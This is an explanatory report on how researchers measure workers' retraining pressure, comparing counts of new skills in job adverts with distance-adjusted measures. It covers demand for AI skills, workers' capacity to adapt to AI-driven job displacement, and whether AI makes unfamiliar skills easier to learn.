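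The comparison by age also compares different people, since the 50-year-olds in the surveys mostly went to college in the 1980s. If computer science degrees have become more valuable since then, younger graduates would have a larger advantage even if nobody's skills had gone out of date. A separate survey that goes back to 1993 shows a similar pattern, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. Deming and Noray also acknowledge that differences in promotion and training between careers contribute to the results.

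If skill change caused all of the decline, its cost would be modest in any one year. A fall in the advantage from 30% to 20% over 26 years means earnings grow 0.3% to 0.4% a year more slowly. Without education graduates, the figure is a little over 1% a year, which adds up to about a quarter of earnings by age 50. These results cover only college graduates, so they give no comparable figure for batchmakers.

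### Skill gaps in fast-changing jobs

Surveys of employees' skills come closer to measuring retraining pressure than earnings do. *When jobs change* (Kelly, Redmond and Brosnan, 2026) combines such a survey with about 70 million online job adverts from the European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom. Between 2019 and 2023, skill requirements changed most in STEM-related occupations and least in lower-skilled manual ones. Employees in fast-changing jobs were more likely to have skill deficits.

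The measure appears to be close to Deming and Noray's. An earlier version of the research in *COMPARE I*, Redmond, Brosnan and Kelly (2024), also calls it "SkillChange" and illustrates it with changes in the proportion of adverts that list each skill for finance professionals in Ireland. The measure groups skills with ESCO, the European classification of skills and occupations, but nothing suggests that it gives more weight to skills that are further apart.

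This is the most direct evidence that counts of new skills at least partly reflect how much retraining workers need. If the new skills in technical jobs were close enough to the old ones to learn with almost no effort, employees in those jobs should have no more skill gaps than anyone else. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that lower-skilled manual workers face the most pressure, since their jobs changed least and the jobs that changed most had more skill gaps.

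This link doesn't settle the dispute, however. The measure scores each occupation separately in each country, so some of the link may come from comparing the same occupation across countries. Finance professionals might have more skill gaps in a country where their work changed quickly than in one where it changed slowly. Counts and distance would both predict that, because more change of the same kind raises both.

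The survey has limits too. In the 2024 version, the data on skill gaps come from 2021, halfway through the period over which the researchers measured change, so some employees answered before the new requirements reached them. Employees may also judge themselves by different standards. A programmer surrounded by new tools may be aware of how much they don't know, while a batchmaker may not realise that employers elsewhere have started to ask for database skills.

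Training weakened the link between fast change and skill deficits. Kelly and colleagues found that seminars and workshops were the most effective. Formal courses and on-the-job training were each less effective on their own, but helped when combined with other training. The 2024 report described on-the-job training more positively, as a critical factor.

Seminars and workshops are usually short, so if they close many of the skill gaps in fast-changing jobs, those gaps may be fairly small, as distance-adjusted measures imply for technical work. But employers may send workers with small gaps to workshops and those with large gaps on longer courses, which would make workshops look more effective than they are.

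In *The Impact of Digital Technologies on Skills-to-Job Mismatches*, Santiago-Vela found that when German workplaces adopt new digital technology, more employees lack skills they need, and fewer have skills that their job doesn't use. Some of the new requirements may therefore be for skills that workers already had, which no measure based on job adverts can detect.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

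There is strong evidence that moves between occupations follow skill distance, but it can't simply be applied to workers who stay in their occupation. Workers who change occupation can avoid the most distant jobs, which is why real moves are so short, but workers whose occupation changes around them have less choice. If employers want batchmakers to use databases, a batchmaker has to learn to use them, find an employer that doesn't require it, or leave the occupation. Distance could therefore matter more within an occupation than the studies of moves suggest.

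Workers who stay in an occupation also have advantages, since they keep using their old skills, can learn from colleagues and may have years to adapt before an employer insists on a new skill. To test whether workers keep up with changes in their own occupation, Dupuy and colleagues assumed that they don't and measured distances from the skills their job required in 2011. In the February version, the link between distance and job moves was then no longer statistically significant, which the researchers took as a sign that workers learn on the job. In the August version, the link was about as strong as when they assumed workers do keep up, so the moves fit either assumption.

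The evidence for counts is better for change within occupations, but it shows only that the amount of change matters, not that every new skill matters equally. Many small steps can still add up to a meaningful amount of retraining, as in the earlier examples with a fixed number of hours per skill. The German pay estimates are compatible with this, because graduates who changed occupation lost 10% of their pay even at zero distance. But that loss comes from leaving an occupation, so it is weak evidence that each new skill requires a fixed amount of retraining.

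Researchers could use data on skill gaps to test the two measures against each other. Kelly and colleagues have published their figures for skill change by occupation, so a researcher could calculate a distance-adjusted score from adverts for the same occupations and countries, then see which score better predicts who lacks skills. Occupations where the two disagree would be most informative, such as manual jobs with few but unfamiliar new skills. If workers in those jobs report more gaps than the count predicts, distance captures gaps that the count misses. If they don't, the large distances may reflect how the measure is built, or skills workers already had.

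## What do counts and distances say about re-skilling for AI?

Recent counts show that employers ask for AI skills mainly in technical jobs, but counts don't measure how hard those skills are to learn. No one appears to have published a distance-adjusted ranking of occupations based on job adverts from after 2022. The ranking by Tong and colleagues ends in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT.

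Readers can easily miss this gap. Allwork.Space's *Lower-Paid Workers Face Harshest Reskilling Pressure, Study Shows* (2025) reported that lower-wage roles "now demand new skills faster than higher-paid jobs", although the adverts were seven to 15 years old.

Studies of more recent adverts treat all skills as equally different from one another. Lightcast's index, which compares 2021 with 2024, does this. So does *Navigating AI-Driven Skill Change* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares adverts from before and after ChatGPT for seven occupations in Singapore and the United States. One of its measures counts how many of each occupation's 25 most distinctive skills changed.

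"Re-skilling for AI" can mean learning to build AI systems, learning to use them, or learning something else because AI has taken over part of the job. Counts of AI skills cover the first kind of learning well and the second less well, and they leave out the third.

### Three recent counts

The broadest count comes from International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff. In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for new skills of every kind in Lightcast job adverts from six countries. They call a skill new if less than 1% of its mentions in American adverts from 2010 to 2024 came in the first two years, after adjusting for the growing number of adverts. A skill that employers requested equally often every year would have about 13% of its mentions in those two years.

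By this definition, about 10% of vacancies in advanced economies list at least one new skill, compared with about 5% in Brazil and South Africa. Deming and Noray found a new skill in 29% of American adverts in 2019, but they defined "new" differently, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that change has slowed.

More than half of the new skills involve information technology, and nearly a third of those involve AI. Jaumotte and colleagues used a language model to sort the AI skills into developer skills, needed to build AI systems (such as the programming library PyTorch), and user skills, needed to use them (such as ChatGPT). In 2024, about half of the American job adverts that mentioned AI skills named only user skills, a quarter named only developer skills, and a quarter named both.

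For *By Degree(s)*, Galeano, Hodge and Ruder (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta searched 427.6 million American job adverts for 349 AI skills. They took 294 of these from Lightcast's categories for AI, machine learning and language processing, and added 55 themselves. The share of adverts that listed at least one of the skills rose from 0.5% in 2010 to 1.7% in 2024, but it varied greatly between jobs.

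| Adverts in 2024 | Share asking for an AI skill |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 12.3% |
| Every other broad occupational group | 3.2% or less |
| Office support, production, transport | Under 1% |
| Bachelor's degree required | 4.7% |
| Associate's degree required | 1.4% |
| High-school diploma required | 0.5% |

Even among jobs that don't require a bachelor's degree, the growth was mostly in computing. A technician with an associate's degree may therefore need AI skills, but most job adverts for batchmakers still don't mention them.

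The third count comes from *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues, 2026). It covers 75 million job adverts from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between September 2018 and December 2023. A language model extracted 4 million distinct skills from the adverts, and a second program sorted them into eight groups, such as AI, data, judgement and social skills. AI skills appeared in about 2% of adverts over the whole period, and demand for them grew by 29%.

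The three definitions of an AI skill differ:

| Count | What counts as an AI skill | Share of adverts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaumotte and colleagues | Building or using AI, if the skill is new since 2010–11 | Almost 5% (US, early 2025) | AI skills that were already common in 2010 |
| Galeano and colleagues | Any of 349 listed skills | 1.7% (US, 2024) | AI work described in other words |
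| Feimi and colleagues | Building or running AI systems | 2% (four European countries, 2018–2023) | Using AI tools built by others |

Both American figures come from Lightcast's job adverts, yet one is almost three times the other. Growth between 2024 and early 2025 could explain some of the difference, but different definitions of AI skills probably explain more. A statement that 2% or 5% of jobs "need AI skills" therefore means little without the list of skills counted.

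The European study also estimated how AI changes skill requirements within an occupation. As AI became better at the abilities an occupation uses, demand for AI skills in that occupation rose by 13.2% a year and demand for data skills by 2.5%, while demand for social skills fell by 2.5%. These percentages are relative to each skill's usual level, which is very low for AI skills. Only the last 13 months of the data come after ChatGPT's release.

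*From Tasks to Skills* (Wang and Jiao, 2026) found that occupations had fewer hard skills and a wider variety of soft skills listed after generative AI spread. This could be consistent with the European result, since employers can ask for a greater variety of social skills while mentioning them less often. It also shows why a count of AI skills is incomplete. If AI does some of the technical work, workers may newly need to deal with clients, which a list of AI skills would not include.

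### When AI changes the adverts

Lee, Yang and colleagues found that adverts for several occupations, including risk managers, mentioned AI and machine learning less often after 2022 than before. They suggest that employers mentioned AI less because it had become part of the ordinary software for the job. Their count can't distinguish this from a loss of interest among employers, but if they are right, mentions of AI can fall while more workers have to learn to use it.

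Employers also use AI to write job adverts. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (Chen, Sun and Yuan, 2026) cites an experiment by Wiles and Horton (2025) in which employers given AI-written drafts posted more jobs but described them less informatively. Skill lists based on such adverts could change even if the work stayed the same.

Chen, Sun and Yuan found a different effect in 14 million job adverts from Chinese listed companies. Companies with more AI patents asked for more skills, including both skills in the standard description of the occupation and skills outside it. They also used fewer vague phrases, such as "familiar with", so part of the growth in their skill lists may come from clearer writing.

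Both effects make it harder to extend any advert-based measure beyond 2022. Even a distance-adjusted measure would be affected, because if an AI tool adds a standard phrase to thousands of adverts, many occupations could move in the same direction.

### New to the labour market or new to the occupation

If employers started asking food batchmakers for database administration, the IMF staff's count would probably not include it as a new skill, because employers already wanted database administrators in 2010. But batchmakers would have as much to learn as if the skill were new.

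A count by one of the same researchers does include such cases. *Occupational Skill Mixing Under Breakthrough GPTs* (Li, 2026) compares American job adverts from 2010 and 2024. ("GPTs" here means general-purpose technologies, such as computing, not the models behind ChatGPT.) Li calls a skill "mixed" if an occupation's adverts listed it in 2024 but not in 2010, when other occupations' adverts already listed it.

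On average, 47.6% of the skills in an occupation's 2024 adverts were missing from its 2010 adverts. Li writes in the introduction that almost all of these were mixed skills, but later gives their share as 45.4%. That is probably a share of all the skills listed in 2024, since 45.4 is almost all of 47.6.

Changing the definition of a new skill reverses the ranking of occupations. Jaumotte and colleagues found new skills mainly in adverts for managers, professionals and technicians. Li found mixed skills in 48% to 62% of adverts for farm workers, craft workers, machine operators and elementary occupations, but only 28% to 38% of adverts for high-skill occupations. Neither study uses skill distance, so lower-skilled occupations can rank higher simply because the count includes skills that are new to them but already used in other occupations.

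A shortage of adverts may exaggerate this result, especially for manual occupations. Skills that employers already wanted in 2010 could be missing from that year's adverts by chance, and would then look new when they appeared in 2024.

Li's data also give a rough idea of distance. By 2024, more than 4,600 skills from professionals' adverts had spread to elementary occupations and machine operators, while fewer than 2,600 had spread to technicians and managers. This suggests that lower-skilled occupations are gaining skills from very different kinds of work. But technicians and managers may already have shared many skills with professionals in 2010, which would leave fewer for them to gain.

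### How far AI skills are from existing ones

There seems to be no published figure for the distance between AI skills and what software developers or clerks already know. The best indirect evidence is which skills employers request together.

For *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026), Hilman and Koltai collected AI-related job adverts in ten countries between December 2025 and May 2026. In every country, about three-quarters to four-fifths of the adverts were for STEM occupations. The adverts repeatedly asked for the same combination of Python, the database language SQL, machine learning and data analysis.

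Because employers request Python and machine-learning libraries together, a method such as word2vec would place these skills close together. A developer who knows Python would therefore have a small distance to cover when adding a machine-learning library. This is partly right, since the library uses a familiar language and tools. But a developer who has never trained a model also has to learn how to prepare data and test whether the model works, and the distance could understate how much learning that takes.

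The study doesn't show how AI is changing other occupations. Hilman and Koltai searched for adverts about AI, data science and data analytics, so it is unsurprising that Python and data analysis appear in the results. They describe the AI-intensive occupations as converging, but six months of adverts can show only that these occupations are alike, not whether they have become more so.

A job advert for a clerk who checks AI-generated letters or records might not mention AI. In the European study's scheme, this checking would probably count as judgement, which includes interpreting and weighing evidence. Demand for judgement rose by 17% between 2018 and 2023, but the researchers found no clear effect of AI on it within occupations. Clerical workers were among the most exposed to AI, so many may have new checking to do that does not appear in any count of AI skills.

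If the clerk's advert does name ChatGPT, a distance measure could make the skill look harder to learn than it is. If most adverts that mention ChatGPT were for technical jobs, its vector would lie near Python's and far from filing's, even though people can use ChatGPT by typing ordinary sentences. The clerk may also know better than a programmer what a correct letter looks like.

Suppose again that learning each skill takes 10 hours plus 100 hours per unit of distance. A developer who adds a library at a distance of 0.1 needs 20 hours. If the clerk's new skill appears to be 0.8 away but is actually 0.2 away, the estimate is 90 hours when the clerk needs only 30.

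We can't settle the question with the published skill vectors, because Tong and colleagues trained them on job adverts from before ChatGPT. The meaning of older skill labels may also have changed. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024), skills related to machine learning fell from 40–50% of AI skill mentions in 2010–2016 to 30% in 2024, while general AI skills rose from 10–20% to 45%. Employers who asked for "artificial intelligence" in 2012 probably wanted someone to build it, but now they may want someone to use it.

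Pay is another clue to how long skills take to learn, since skills that take longer should be scarcer and so better paid. Jaumotte and colleagues compared American job adverts that matched on occupation, industry, county, year and number of listed skills. Adverts with AI-developer skills offered over 8% more pay, while those with AI-user skills offered only about 2% more. This fits the idea that using AI is easier to learn than building it. But in Britain, both kinds of skill were associated with about 8% more pay.

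Better-paying companies may also be the first to ask for new skills. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, also compared adverts within the same company and still found that those asking for new skills offered 2% to 4% more pay. That result covers new skills in general, so it doesn't explain the difference between Britain and the United States.

### Who could change jobs if AI took theirs?

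Some workers may lose their jobs to AI rather than need new skills to keep them. How easily they could find other work depends partly on how similar their skills are to those used in other occupations. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) includes this similarity in an index of "adaptive capacity", or how well workers could cope with losing their job and moving to another.

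The index covers 356 occupations and has four components:

- **Savings:** the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, and subtracting unsecured debt.
- **Skill transferability:** how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local job market:** how densely employed people are concentrated in the areas where the occupation's workers live.
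- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

To measure transferability, they describe each occupation by how important O\*NET rates various skills and work activities. They convert each rating to a percentile, so that all the skills are on the same scale, and calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of occupations. Then:

transferability = sum over other occupations of (employment × similarity × (1 + projected growth)) / sum over other occupations of (employment × (1 + projected growth))

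Suppose a clerk could move into only two occupations. One has 3 million workers, a similarity of 0.9 and a projected decline of 10%. The other has 1 million workers, a similarity of 0.5 and projected growth of 20%. The clerk's transferability is (2.43 + 0.60) / (2.7 + 1.2), or 0.78. Without the growth projections it would be 0.80, so even quite different projections change the result only slightly.

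They standardise the four components, average them with equal weight, and convert the result to a percentile. A score of 14 means the occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 14% of American workers.

They then compare these scores with AI exposure, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model of GPT-4's generation could double a worker's productivity. Exposure doesn't mean the job will disappear. The figures below are for some of the most exposed occupations.

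| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 |

Web designers are more exposed to AI than secretaries, but secretaries look far more vulnerable when adaptive capacity is included. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million have above-average adaptive capacity and another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for it. About 86% of this last group are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

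The figure of 6.1 million is sensitive to the cut-off score of 25. It covers ten occupations, but 3.8 million of the workers are in just three of them (general office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents), which score between 22 and 24. Another version of the study, by Manning and Aguirre for a book, covers 300 occupations and gives a total of 3.3 million. In both versions, the most vulnerable workers are mainly clerical.

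Highly exposed professionals tend to score well largely because they have savings to live on while they look for work, so skill similarity is not the main reason for the contrast between web designers and secretaries. Across occupations, AI exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with skill transferability. Computer programmers also have savings, but they score only moderately among the most exposed occupations, which Manning and Aguirre attribute to specialised skills or an older workforce in such jobs.

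Transferability also differs from retraining pressure because it compares a worker's occupation with other occupations, not with the skills that AI adds to the worker's own job. For example, a programmer could learn a new AI library quickly and still find it hard to move into another line of work.

Like the German and French studies of job moves, the index treats any two skills as equally different. It also gives a move between two jobs the same similarity score in either direction. Manning and Aguirre cite evidence from Neffke and colleagues (2024) that direction matters. Displaced workers who moved to more demanding jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, but those who moved to less demanding jobs never did.

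A more serious problem is that AI may affect similar occupations at the same time. A secretary's skills are probably closest to those of other office workers, whose jobs are also highly exposed. The formula counts that similarity as an advantage unless official projections already show those jobs declining. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their index may be most informative when one occupation loses jobs while related ones remain stable.

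### Whether AI makes skills easier to learn

AI can change what workers have to learn as well as how quickly they learn it. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish three ways AI can affect a task. If AI only makes the task faster, the worker still needs the same skills. If it simplifies the task, less skill is enough, and if it automates the task entirely, the worker may not need the skill at all. Skill distances measured from job adverts don't reflect any of these differences.

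In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters said they had used ChatGPT to learn skills on the job, while some junior recruiters feared that they couldn't do parts of their work without AI. One said this of the whole job. The interviews didn't measure how long anyone took to learn a skill or how well they could use it without help.

AI's effect on re-skilling may depend on the job. Lee, Yang and colleagues describe an argument by Sigelman and colleagues (2025) at the Burning Glass Institute, a research organisation. In jobs where people need a lot of established knowledge before they can be productive, AI can shorten the learning and make the jobs easier to enter. In jobs where people build expertise over years, AI tends to automate the simple tasks that beginners learn from. The same tool could therefore make one unfamiliar skill easier to learn and leave workers fewer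 chances to practise another.

If AI mainly helps with unfamiliar skills, distance will matter less. In the earlier example, a programmer had to learn three skills at a distance of 0.1, and a batchmaker had to learn one at a distance of 0.8. The table shows what happens if AI lowers the hours needed per unit of distance but not the fixed 10 hours per skill.

| Hours per unit of distance | Programmer | Batchmaker |
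|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 hours | 90 hours |
| 50 | 45 hours | 50 hours |
| 25 | 37.5 hours | 30 hours |

Below 40 hours per unit of distance, the programmer needs more retraining than the batchmaker, which matches the ranking by number of new skills. AI could have the opposite effect if it instead reduces the fixed time each new skill takes, for example by finding documentation and setting up software, because the programmer would then save three times as many hours as the batchmaker. A programmer can also often tell when AI has written faulty code in a new language, while someone who has never used a database may not notice a wrong answer.

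To measure these effects, researchers would need to teach workers skills at different distances from what they already know, with and without AI, and then test them without AI. A worker who performs well only with AI can skip the retraining as long as the tool is available and reliable. But if the job includes checking the tool's work, the worker may still have to learn most of the skill.
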